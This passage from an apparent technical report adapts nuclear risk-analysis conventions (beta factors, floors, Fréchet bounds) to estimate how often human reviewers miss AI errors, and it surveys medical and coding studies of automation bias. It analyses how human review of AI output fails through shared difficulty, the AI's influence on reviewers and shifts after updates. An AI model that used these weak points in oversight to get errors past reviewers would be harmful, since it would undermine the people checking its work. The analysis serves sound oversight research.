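In practice the residual is between 0.00001 and 0.0001. If the identified scenarios add up to 0.0003, adding a residual of 0.0001 gives 0.0004, whereas a floor of 0.0001 leaves the total at 0.0003. Unforeseen causes remain even when analysts have identified others, but a floor allows for them only when the identified scenarios add up to less than the floor.

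EPRI proposed a graded set of minimums in 2010:

| What the analyst is estimating | Conditions | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One simple action | Time is short or distraction is possible | 1 in 10,000 |
| | Practised response, plenty of time, low workload | 1 in 100,000 |
| | As above, with very long time and many indications | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One function with several ways to succeed | Low dependence between first and last attempts | 1 in 10,000 |
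| | Very low dependence | 1 in 100,000 |
| | Practised response, very long time, many indications | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Several human failures in one accident | Low dependence | 1 in 100,000 |
| | Very low dependence | 1 in 1,000,000 |

EPRI sets no minimum if the analyst judges the failures fully independent, whereas a strict reading of the NRC's advice would apply the limit to independent failures too. EPRI also allows a minimum to replace a calculated value that looks too high. In one type of reactor, for example, operators may have tens of hours to start cooling the pool that absorbs the reactor's heat. The usual methods put the chance that they never do so at about 1 in 100,000, which can make this failure a leading contributor to the plant's risk. EPRI considers this unreasonable.

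EPRI's report says that the limits from the NRC, NARA and others reflect their authors' judgements and expectations, and that "none is grounded on objective evidence". EPRI's own table also rests on judgement. It gives 1 in 10,000 for a simple action because that is somewhat lower than a typical hardware failure probability, and 1 in 1,000,000 because failure is "almost inconceivable" in the conditions that value covers. It includes 1 in 100,000 because that lies between the other two.

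Six American utilities answered an informal survey in the same report, one of them separately for two plants, and there was little agreement among them. Some had no minimum for combinations of human failures, while others used 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 2,000,000, sometimes depending on how many hours the operators would have. One utility had no minimum for combinations but in practice allowed no single action a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. Minimums for single actions rarely made a difference. They replaced the calculated value for two of 87 actions at one plant and for none of 124 at two others.

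### The floor in EPRI's 2025 method

EPRI's 2025 method replaces default dependence with named shared causes but still includes a minimum joint probability. Thornsbury and colleagues describe an "unanalyzed dependencies" event, which analysts add to the fault tree alongside almost every human failure that could occur after an accident starts, to represent whatever the named causes leave out. The 2024 American standard for nuclear risk assessment requires analysts to define a minimum value of this kind.

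The new method also derives its 0.0005 for a crew that concentrates on the wrong problem from the older table. Thornsbury and colleagues start from EPRI's 2010 figure for low dependence, 0.00001. They raise it to 0.00005 because it is so uncertain, then multiply by ten if the operators have less than an hour, since extra staff might not arrive in time. The direct estimate for the pump seals is therefore based entirely on a number that EPRI chose by judgement 15 years earlier.

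### Distorted rankings and unknown causes

Nuclear operators use risk models to decide which accidents to train for and which equipment to improve, so they need the models to get the ranking of risks right as well as the total. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016), in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA*, argue that applying a minimum joint probability everywhere distorts the ranking. When the minimum replaces both calculated values, an accident with two or three chances to recover can end up with the same probability as one with four or five. Training planners then cannot tell from the probabilities that the second accident is better defended.

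A floor can also lead the model to count the same cause more than once. Presley and colleagues give an example in which two combinations of three human failures follow the same initial fault, and each calculated probability is so small that the analyst replaces it with a floor of 0.00001. The model adds these to get 0.00002. But if the floor represents a heart attack that disables the crew, that one event would cause both combinations, and the true total would be 0.00001. With hundreds of combinations, the excess could be large. In 2010, EPRI had already suggested entering the floor as a single named event for failures that belong to the same function, so that the software counts it only once. The "unanalyzed dependencies" event applies this idea across the whole model.

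EPRI reports that a minimum joint probability of 0.00001 has moved some NRC inspection findings from "very low risk" to a higher category, particularly for reactors that were shut down at the time, where safety depends heavily on operators. In plants with a lot of backup equipment, these minimums may become one of the largest contributors to the calculated risk.

The most important practical objection to a floor is that it doesn't identify what to improve. If the model shows that a confusing procedure accounts for much of the risk, the operator can rewrite it. A floor isn't tied to a specific cause, so the operator has nothing to fix, and improvements elsewhere don't lower it.

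EPRI replies that a floor is a placeholder for causes nobody has thought of. Such causes do occur in practice. Presley and colleagues cite a review of 35 events at nuclear plants, most of which involved between 6 and 12 small failures that were individually unimportant but added up. The most common failures were poor command and control, inadequate maintenance, inadequate procedures and known problems that nobody had corrected. Risk models usually leave these out, and an organisation with such problems would probably have them in several safeguards at once. A floor also matters because risk software discards combinations of failures whose probability falls below a cut-off. Without a floor, an unjustified assumption of independence could remove a dangerous combination before a regulator saw it.

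Presley and colleagues propose a compromise in which the floor is left out of the main calculation and used as a test. The analyst first calculates the best estimate, then repeats the calculation with a minimum of 0.00001 or 0.000001. If the decision stays the same, the analysis ends. Otherwise, the analyst identifies the accidents responsible for the change and describes how each would unfold, including what would interrupt a chain of mistakes, so that decision-makers can judge whether the floor is reasonable there. Presley and colleagues acknowledge that neither value has a particular technical basis, but both are customary and match common decision thresholds. EPRI suggested in 2010 that analysts could instead find the floor value at which the decision would change and judge whether that value is believable.

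This seems the best use of a floor, since the analyst no longer needs to defend the number itself. It works less well when the calculated figure is based on very little evidence, because the comparison starts from an estimate that may already be too low.

### Whether the numbers carry over to AI review

A beta factor can be sensibly defined for an AI and its reviewer as the share of the AI's errors whose cause also makes the reviewer miss them. But the published values reflect hardware defences. The 2024 checklist covers whether power cables run separately, whether redundant sensors are far enough apart and whether the channels have separate supplies. A person and an AI would pass most such checks easily and get a low beta for reasons unrelated to errors of judgement.

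One question on the list does apply to review, namely whether the links between channels prevent them from exchanging any information except what they need for testing or voting. For an AI and its reviewer the answer is clearly no, because the reviewer's job is to read what the AI has produced.

The software scoring is closer to the problem because it gives heavy weight to shared inputs. Shorthill and colleagues restrict it to identical components, but suppose an analyst applied it to an AI and a human reviewer. A reviewer who is completely unlike the AI, but sees only what the AI provides, would get a beta of about 0.24 with ideal grades for everything else. If the reviewer worked from a separate source, beta would fall to the minimum of 0.001. With the smaller-rate rule, the credit in the running example would be about 3 for the first reviewer and almost 10 for the second. It is believable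 that a separate source lowers beta, and this agrees with the view that separate evidence is the best reason to assume less than complete dependence. But the values are not believable, because a beta of 0.001 would mean that the cause of an AI error also misled the reviewer in only one error in a thousand.

Two experiments with AI suggest betas well above 0.3, the worst score on Humphreys's scale for hardware. The committees and the AI model that Shi and colleagues tested were wrong together on 22% of items, which the smaller-rate formula reproduces with a beta of a little over 0.5. In the Grok experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the second agent failed on every task the first one failed, which corresponds to a beta of 1. Neither experiment involved a person reviewing an AI's answer.

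A minimum set for trained crews carries over even less well. In a nuclear model, analysts multiply the frequency of the initial fault by the probability that the operators then fail. The AI's error takes the place of the initial fault, so the equivalent of the NRC's limit is a minimum on the conditional miss rate. A minimum of 0.00001 would allow a credit of up to 100,000. In the running example, an analyst would reach it only by increasing the number of reviewers to five and assuming that they all missed errors independently. With fewer reviewers, the estimated joint failure probability could be too low by a factor of thousands and the minimum would still have no effect.

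A reviewer approving a stream of AI outputs also usually works without any of the conditions that EPRI attaches to its joint minimums. For low dependence, enough time must pass for the plant to show that the first response failed, the procedures must require continuous monitoring and clearly state the next step, and an independent crew member must watch for the need to act. Very low dependence also requires an alarm. EPRI's table has no minimum for cases that don't meet these conditions, so the analyst has to use whatever the dependence calculation gives.

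The idea behind the MERMOS residual could still be useful if the number came from the review process. An organisation could examine AI errors discovered later and count those that nobody could have spotted from the material the reviewer had, for example because the AI and the reviewer both relied on an incorrect patient record. Suppose it finds 4 in 50, or 8%. If the reviewer misses 10% of the rest, as in a test with planted errors, the conditional miss rate is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.10 ≈ 0.17, and the credit is about 6 instead of 10.

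The 8% is a beta factor in the original sense, measured on the AI's own errors. It also avoids the complaint that floors give no guidance, because the organisation knows which records misled both the AI and the reviewer and can give the reviewer another source. However, 4 in 50 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The true share is probably above 8%, because the count covers only errors that somebody eventually noticed, and errors that fooled both the AI and the reviewer are the most likely to stay hidden.

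## How reviewing AI output can break the bounds

The conventions described so far start from measured failure rates and then allow for how the failures overlap. This works if the failures overlap because some cases are hard for everyone. The AI and the reviewer then fail together more often than chance would suggest, but each still fails as often as when tested alone. The method doesn't work if the overlap arises because the AI influences the reviewer. A reviewer who has seen the AI's answer may look at the case differently, so a miss rate measured without the AI may no longer apply.

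### Cases that are hard for both

Software engineers worked out the effect of shared difficulty in the 1980s. They had hoped that separate teams writing the same program would make unrelated mistakes, so that two versions running side by side would be far safer than one. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 programs and a million test cases. The programs failed together much more often than if their failures had been independent. On average, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were still about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups did worse than some single programs.

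Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee offered an explanation in 1985. They gave each case a difficulty, meaning the chance that a program written for the task would fail on it. Even if two teams never communicate, both of their programs will tend to fail on the difficult cases. One program's failure is therefore evidence that the case is difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail too. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, 99% of cases are trivial and the rest vary in difficulty. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together with probability 0.0000336, but in the example the probability is 0.0037, which is 110 times higher.

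In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the result to programs written by different methods, where cases that are hard for one may be easy for the other. Their version suits an AI and its reviewer. Let a(x) be the chance that the AI errs on case x, and h(x) the chance that the reviewer would miss an error in it. The averages of these over all cases are p_A and p_H. If the two fail independently on any one case, then:

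joint failure probability = p_A × p_H + covariance of a(x) and h(x)

The covariance is the average, across cases, of a(x)'s deviation from its average multiplied by h(x)'s deviation from its own. It is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both, and zero if all cases are equally hard for at least one of them.

The running example can show this with two kinds of case:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
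|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| AI error rate | 0.5% | 8% | 2% |
| Reviewer miss rate | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| AI errors | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| AI errors the reviewer misses | 2 | 48 | 50 |

Harm gets through in 0.5% of cases. If the AI and the reviewer failed independently, the rate would be 0.2%, and the covariance between their failures adds the other 0.3 percentage points. The reviewer misses 10% of errors on average but 25% of the AI's errors, because most of those fall in the hard cases, where the reviewer is weakest. This dependence arises even though the reviewer has never seen the AI's answers.

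Neither p_A nor p_H has changed, so the Fréchet limit of 0.02 still holds, as does the bound from complete dependence. Three less pessimistic conventions give values that are too low. A cap of 0.1 gives 0.002, a beta factor of 0.1 applied to the smaller rate gives 0.0038, and THERP's moderate level gives 0.0046. THERP's high level gives 0.011, which is conservative.

Dependence can also reduce the number of errors that get through. If the reviewer missed 2% of errors in the cases that are hard for the AI, and 12% in the others, p_H would still be 10%, but 8 errors in 10,000 cases would get through instead of 20. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming this in a real application. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* includes a proof that the covariance between the two failure rates can't be negative if a single underlying difficulty drives both.

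Two AI systems seem more likely to find the same cases difficult than an AI system and a person are. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the Knight and Leveson test on 48 programs written by AI coding agents. The programs did not fail independently, and programs from different agents and in different programming languages failed on the same inputs. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, the correlations between AI models' correctness on legal images were 0.66 to 0.84, at least twice those between people and models. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of human committees and a model, and 0.60 between two models. Adding a person to an AI system is therefore likely to help more than adding a second AI.

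*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measuring the overlap by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own errors by the reviewer's miss rate on errors from another source. The ratio is 1 if the failures are independent and 2.5 in the two-class example. The paper recommends calculating it separately for each type of error, because a reviewer's failures may be independent of the AI's for one type and closely linked for another.

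### When the AI's answer changes the reviewer

In an earlier example, the AI erred in 20% of cases and the reviewer would miss 5% of errors. The Fréchet limit was 0.05 and the credit was at least 4, provided that the 5% still held when the reviewer saw the AI's output. Suppose testers measured the 5% by having the reviewer judge cases without the AI, but the reviewer passes 60% of the AI's errors when its answer is on the screen. Harm then gets through in 0.20 × 0.60 = 12% of cases, more than twice the limit, and the credit is only 1.7.

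Fréchet's result still holds, but the analyst has used the wrong miss rate. The limit requires the reviewer's miss rate under the conditions of the review. That rate must be at least 12% here, because the reviewer lets errors through in 12% of all cases. The 5% rate applies to a reviewer working under different conditions, so it does not limit m. The only remaining upper limit on m is the AI's error rate, 0.20.

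| Convention, using the unaided 5% | Joint failure probability |
|---|---|
| Independence product | 0.010 |
| Beta factor of 0.1, applied to the smaller rate | 0.014 |
| Cap of 0.1 | 0.020 |
| Fréchet upper limit | 0.050 |
| THERP, high dependence | 0.105 |
| True value | 0.120 |
| Complete dependence | 0.200 |

Complete dependence is the only convention in the table that is still conservative, because it doesn't use the reviewer's rate. Herberger and Boring's correction does use that rate, so here it would limit the conditional probability to 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 and bring the estimate back down to 0.05.

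The AI's influence on the reviewer cannot break the Fréchet limit in the running example, because the AI errs less often than the reviewer and the limit is already the AI's error rate. The limit can break when the reviewer does better than the AI in separate tests. An analyst then has the strongest reason to claim credit for the review, and relies on the reviewer's error rate from those tests to support the claim.

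Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed a computer aid that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays to catch what readers overlook. Readers were supposed to study the film before looking at the marks. If they did, and gave marked areas the same attention as areas they found themselves, the covariance formula would apply to overlooked areas. But Strigini and colleagues could not be sure that readers followed this procedure, even if they meant to, so their model has two failure rates for the reader, one for cases where the machine had worked and another for cases where it had failed. This model needs no assumption about how the machine affects the reader.

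They also warn against treating the reader's failure rate after a machine failure as the unaided rate. Readers might rely on the machine, or distrust it and find its marks distracting. The rates can also drift as readers become more complacent or learn to spot the machine's mistakes. Shi and colleagues found that people with an AI model's help corrected fewer of its errors, although the researchers couldn't establish that they had assigned people to the conditions at random.

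Asking the reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the AI's answer may restore the unaided miss rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends this and predicts that it would reduce the overlap in errors, but reports no experiment of its own. The 5% would then apply to the recorded judgement, but it would apply to the final decision only if the reviewer couldn't abandon a correct judgement after seeing the AI's wrong answer, for instance because a second person settles every disagreement.

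Error counts from a review process in use don't show whether the AI and the reviewer fail on the same cases because the AI influenced the reviewer or because both found those cases hard. In the two-class example, the reviewer never sees an AI answer, yet misses 25% of errors where the AI has erred and would miss 9.7% elsewhere. Strigini and colleagues point out that a large gap between a reader's two failure rates may mean only that the cases are a mix of easy and hard ones. To separate the causes, researchers need the same people to judge the same cases with and without the AI. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed such data from 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without computer aid. They warn that computer aids can make decisions worse and that common assessment methods may miss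 this.

### Correct outputs that the reviewer spoils

Even the AI's error rate is an upper limit only on missed AI errors. A reviewer can also change a correct output into a wrong one. If o is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, then:

final error rate = p_A × m + (1 − p_A) × o

Here m has to include errors that the reviewer notices but replaces with another wrong answer. With p_A = 0.02, m = 0.3 and o = 0.02, the final error rate is 0.006 + 0.0196 = 0.0256. In 10,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 140 of the AI's 200 errors but makes 196 of its 9,800 correct outputs wrong, so there are 56 more wrong outputs after review than before.

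Review reduces the number of wrong outputs only if o is less than p_A × (1 − m)/(1 − p_A), which is about 1.4% here. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.2% and m stayed at 0.3, the threshold would be 0.14%. A reviewer who reduces errors with a less accurate AI can therefore increase them with a more accurate one, even if o and m stay the same.

Shi and colleagues' results show how large this term can be. On 15.5% of all items, their committees were wrong and the AI model, Sonnet, was right. Those items make up 23.7% of the ones Sonnet got right. Replacing all of Sonnet's answers with the committees' would have raised the error rate by almost three percentage points, even though the committees were right on more than a third of the items Sonnet got wrong. The committees answered without seeing Sonnet's answers, and reviewers who could see them would probably change fewer correct answers to wrong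 ones.

Strigini and colleagues have an example with invented but, they say, realistic figures. In ordinary use, 90% of cancers are easy to detect and 10% are difficult:

| | Easy | Difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Machine fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it, machine failed | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses it, machine marked it | 14% | 40% |

The machine fails to mark 10.4% of the cancers, but the reader working with it misses 18.9%. The machine had marked about three quarters of the cancers the reader misses. It only points to places worth examining, so the reader must still decide whether a marked place is cancer. When an AI gives a full answer instead, a reviewer who has the final word can still reject a correct one. If the reader did not change, even a perfect machine would lower the miss rate only to 16.6%, and cutting the machine's failures on easy cancers to a tenth of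 their current rate would lower it only to 18.7%.

No convention in the earlier sections covers spoiled outputs. Even complete dependence assumes only that the reviewer fails to help. If analysts assume that every AI error gets through, the final error rate is at most p_A + (1 − p_A) × o, or 0.0396 in this example.

Measuring o is much easier than measuring m, because correct outputs are plentiful. If a reviewer spoils none of 299 correct outputs, testers can say with 95% confidence that o is below 1%. An organisation can also limit the damage by restricting the reviewer's powers. If the reviewer can only hold an output for a second opinion, a mistaken objection causes a delay instead of an error.

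### Error rates measured on the wrong cases

Every convention that uses p_A assumes that testers measured it on cases like those the AI will be used on. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and that current methods can't use a measurement from one environment to predict reliability in another.

Suppose testers measured the 2% error rate on the mixture of easy and hard cases in the two-class example. The organisation then settles the easy cases with a simple rule and sends the AI only the hard ones. The AI now errs in 8% of its cases and the reviewer misses 30% of those errors, so harm gets through in 2.4% of cases, above the 2% that the analyst reported as the worst possible. The bound fails even though neither the AI nor the reviewer has changed and the analyst assumed complete dependence.

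When the mixture of cases changes, Strigini and colleagues measure the failure rates for each class of case and weight them by how common each class will be. In their mammography example, difficult cancers make up 20% of the trial and 10% of ordinary use, so the reader misses 23.5% of cancers in the trial and 18.9% in use. If the mixture is unknown, an analyst can use the AI's highest error rate in any class. In the two-class example, this gives an upper limit of 8% for any proportion of easy and hard cases. The limit can fail if ordinary use includes a kind of case that the testers never tried, or if the cases within a class are less alike than the testers thought.

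Changing the mixture can also change how the reviewer performs. Trials of mammography aids include a much higher proportion of cancers than the less than 1% found in screening, because otherwise they would take too long. Strigini and colleagues note that this may affect how readers perform. A reviewer who finds an error in every second test case has good reason to keep looking, but in the running example only one output in 50 is wrong. A value of m measured in a test with many errors may therefore be too low.

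### Errors that cluster after an update

An average error rate also doesn't show when the errors happen. An AI that handles 1,000 cases a day for 100 days with an average error rate of 2% might err in 1% of cases on 95 days and in 21% on the five days after a faulty model update. The total is still 2,000 errors in 100,000 cases, so every limit on the average is unaffected. But the AI makes 210 errors on each of those five days, compared with 10 on an ordinary day. If the reviewer misses a tenth of the errors throughout, harmful outputs rise from 1 a day to 21.

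Bounds calculated from an average error rate don't usefully limit the errors on a single day, even if they assume complete dependence. An error rate of 2% over 100 days is compatible with two days on which every output is wrong. This matters if many errors at once do more harm than the same number spread out, for example if a hospital can treat one overdosed patient but not 20 at the same time.

Clustering can also raise the average harm if the reviewer does worse on the same days. An update might produce errors that the reviewer hasn't learned to recognise, or more errors than the reviewer has time to correct. If the reviewer misses half of the errors on the five bad days, 620 errors get through over the 100 days instead of 200. The bad days then act as hard cases, and the covariance formula applies. The complete-dependence bound of 0.02 still holds for the average, but only if p_A includes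 the bad days. Testers who finished before the update would have measured p_A as 0.01.

Littlewood and colleagues recommend a conservative rule for ordinary software: treat a program as new after every change and ignore its earlier record. They argue that a bad fix can reduce reliability without limit. Under this rule, 99% confidence that a changed program fails in no more than one case in 1,000 requires about 4,600 new cases without a failure. At 1,000 cases a day, that would take nearly five days, as long as the whole bad spell in the example.

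A much smaller test would reveal a fault as large as this one. Among 100 outputs checked after the update, testers would expect to find about 21 errors instead of 1. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends remeasuring the ratio of the reviewer's miss rates whenever the model, its vendor or its fine-tuning changes. Measuring this ratio takes longer because testers need enough of the new model's errors to see how many the reviewer misses.

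### Conditions for each bound

The table gives the conditions under which each estimate is conservative. Estimates that use p_A also require it to come from cases like those in use.

| Estimate | What it limits | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Independence product, p_A × p_H | Missed AI errors | The reviewer misses no larger a share of the AI's errors than p_H |
| Fréchet limit, the smaller of p_A and p_H | Missed AI errors | Testers measured p_H with the AI's output in view, on cases that included the AI's own errors |
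| Complete dependence, p_A | Missed AI errors | None |
| Cap on credit, p_A × c | Missed AI errors | m is no higher than c |
| Beta factor | Missed AI errors | The shared part is large enough to cover both shared difficulty and influence |
| Floor | Missed AI errors | Either the floor or the calculated value is at least the true joint failure probability |
| p_A + (1 − p_A) × o | All wrong final outputs | Testers measured o with the AI's output in view |

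To bound the harm on a single day, an analyst needs failure rates that hold for that day. After an update, the only safe value for p_A is 1 until a new test is run.

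## Measured miss rates when the AI is wrong

Researchers can measure m directly by showing people wrong AI outputs and counting how many they miss. Most such studies have tested doctors. The measured values range from about 0.1 to 0.8, and nearly all are at least 0.25.

People often attribute such results to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated answer even when other evidence contradicts it. But m also includes errors the reviewer would have made alone, so only a comparison with unaided work can reveal automation bias.

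Some researchers count every wrong final answer, which gives m. Others count only final answers that match the AI's wrong one, which gives a lower bound on m because it leaves out people who rejected the AI's answer and then gave a different wrong answer.

### Doctors using language models

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches medical texts and cites them, judged whether each cited passage supported that answer, and could change their own. The researchers did not insert CORA's errors, and the invitations did not mention that some of its answers would be wrong.

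The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts also show what happened when CORA was wrong:

| | CORA wrong | CORA right | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 92 | 644 | 736 |
| Physician wrong before seeing CORA's answer | 44 (48%) | 171 (27%) | 215 (29%) |
| Physician wrong afterwards | 61 (66%) | 67 (10%) | 128 (17%) |

Here p_H is 0.29 and m is 0.66. About half of the gap between them comes from shared difficulty, because the physicians alone were wrong on 48% of the questions that CORA got wrong. The other half comes from physicians who were right at first and changed their minds, which happened in 17 of 48 cases. Multiplying the physicians' and CORA's error rates gives a joint failure probability of 3.7%, but the actual figure was 8.3%.

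With 92 wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for m is about 0.56 to 0.75. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the same physicians and questions appear several times. Chanda and colleagues had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the answers may have changed even without it. The physicians remained less accurate than CORA alone, since they were wrong on 67 questions that it had answered correctly.

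In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced suggestions whether or not the doctor could see them, which a computer decided at random for each consultation. When a wrong suggestion was visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When it was hidden, the first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of 47 (40%). After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8), so the AI may have had no effect. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. The paper lists the AI system's maker among its authors' affiliations.

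Those percentages are minimums. Doctors who could see the suggestions got the first diagnosis right in 79 consultations, and in 73 their diagnosis agreed with a correct suggestion. If agreeing with a correct suggestion always meant being right, only 6 correct diagnoses remain for the 51 consultations in which the AI was wrong, so m was 45/51, or 0.88. The same calculation gives 0.70 when the suggestions were hidden. These cases were hard enough that most of the doctors' errors would have happened without the AI.

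In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and had them all diagnose the same 20 published cases. One group worked alone. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a plain diagnosis, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses with the most likely first.

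| Format of the AI's answer | Cases the AI got wrong | Radiologists who gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 5 of 20 | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | 30% |
| List of five | 7 of 20 | 63% to 80% |

The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. The list counts as wrong when its top entry was wrong. In three of those seven cases the right diagnosis was further down the list, but most radiologists chose the top entry. Each group saw only four to seven wrong answers, so a different set of cases could change these figures considerably.

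Doctors trained to question AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group's first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the group with error-free recommendations.

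If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, the physicians got about 62% of those right, so m was about 0.38. Using the trial's adjusted difference between the groups, 18.3 points, would put m at 0.46 instead. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. The others could not have been misled by it, so m was probably higher among those who consulted it.

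### Reading medical images

People who read scans with an AI's help also accept many of its errors. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, the AI was wrong in 12% of cases. Readers followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed a problem and in 76% of those where it raised a false alarm. These figures are approximate, because the paper's shares for false alarms add up to slightly more than 100%. With the AI's help, the readers' overall score on a standard measure of accuracy, on which guessing gets 50%, still rose from 68.9% to 90.0%.

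Breast screening in many countries uses two readers for each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* records how often the second reader corrected an AI that had marked something harmless. Second readers corrected 29 of 46 marks on large calcium deposits, 81 of 177 on small ones and 9 of 42 on benign masses, so the miss rates are 0.37, 0.54 and 0.79, or 0.55 overall.

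Two other recent studies have figures that look much better, but neither gives a usable m. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which adopting a wrong AI answer harmed the pathologist's diagnosis in only 12 observations, or 0.2%. That is a share of all observations, not of those where the AI was wrong. If the AI was wrong in 1% of observations, the 12 cases would be a fifth of its errors, and if it was wrong in 0.4%, they would be half. The count also seems to leave out errors that the pathologist would have made without the AI.

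In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, radiologists looked for fractures and could use an AI if they wished. Across 1,143 cases, the AI made 68 errors and the radiologists made 76. They disagreed in 144 cases, which is exactly 68 + 76, so they never made the same error and m was 0. This is hard to believe, because every other study found shared errors. It would be expected if the researchers had checked only the disagreements and counted agreement as correct, since that would hide any shared errors. An organisation that investigates only the cases where its reviewer overrules the AI would also measure m as 0, even if its reviewer missed some of the AI's errors.

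Concern about this problem predates language models. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi were modelling computer-aided mammography in 2003. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists graded 19.8% of mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. All three groups got about 80% right when the suggestion was correct.

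The corresponding miss rates, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.55, are among the highest in this literature. Later studies with working AI systems have found lower rates in some formats and similar rates in others, so the high rates were not due only to the use of an invented AI.

One of the few miss rates measured in ordinary care is for clinicians checking automated readings of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received drugs they didn't need.

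### Code and documents

There is much less evidence outside medicine. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled experiment in which expert developers received code reviews written by a language model. The reviews helped them find more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found or save them time. The AI's comments drew the developers' attention to the places it commented on. This suggests how a reviewer might miss problems that the AI omits, but the summary gives no miss rate.

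*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes 917 students who worked with AI-written code containing both natural bugs and bugs the researchers had planted, mostly small changes such as a wrong operator or number. Of 2,636 sessions, 89.57% succeeded. Programs are unusual because the person can run them and see them fail, which acts somewhat like an alarm. The 10% of sessions that failed do not give a value of m, since the study counted sessions rather than bugs.

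Checking dictated medical notes has the lowest miss rate. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up consultations, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If both figures are shares of notes, and checkers added no errors of their own, m was about 0.12. Checkers can often spot nonsense words from the note alone. The review warns that omissions are harder to find, because the checker has to notice something that isn't there.

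People who used an AI tool to review default judgments also caught most of its mistakes, so m was below 0.5 for that task.

### Nuclear safety assessment

*AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) applies this research to people who review nuclear risk assessments. Stein, who works at the Breakthrough Institute, an American research organisation, argues that the question for such reviews is "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?", which is a question about m. Regulators have hardly begun to use AI in this way, so the paper has no measurements of nuclear reviewers and relies on studies from medicine, aviation and the military.

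Across several medical studies it cites, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after receiving automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases. These rates don't measure m, because they leave out clinicians who were wrong to begin with and may include cases in which the advice was right. Their closeness to the process industry's 0.1 is therefore misleading. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions, or 3%, while m was 0.66.

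Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) did measure m. Junior doctors interpreted ECGs correctly 57% of the time alone and 48% of the time with a system that the researchers had deliberately made inaccurate, so their miss rate rose from 0.43 to 0.52. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested clinicians in 13 American states on written cases. Accurate AI advice raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points.

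Stein also describes flight simulator experiments with pilots who had said that a false automated alert wouldn't lead them to shut down an engine. When the alert came, they shut the engine down. Asking reviewers whether they would notice an error is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

### How the results compare with 0.1, the unaided rate and 1

The table below leaves out studies that don't allow an estimate of m. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. They treat every decision as independent, so they are somewhat too narrow. "At least" marks studies that counted only answers matching the AI's. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

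| Task | AI outputs wrong | Miss rate without AI | m | Credit (1/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology questions | 12.5% | 0.29 overall, 0.48 on the same questions | 0.66 (0.56–0.75) | 1.5 |
| Simulated consultations | 36% | at least 0.40 | at least 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | at most 1.8 |
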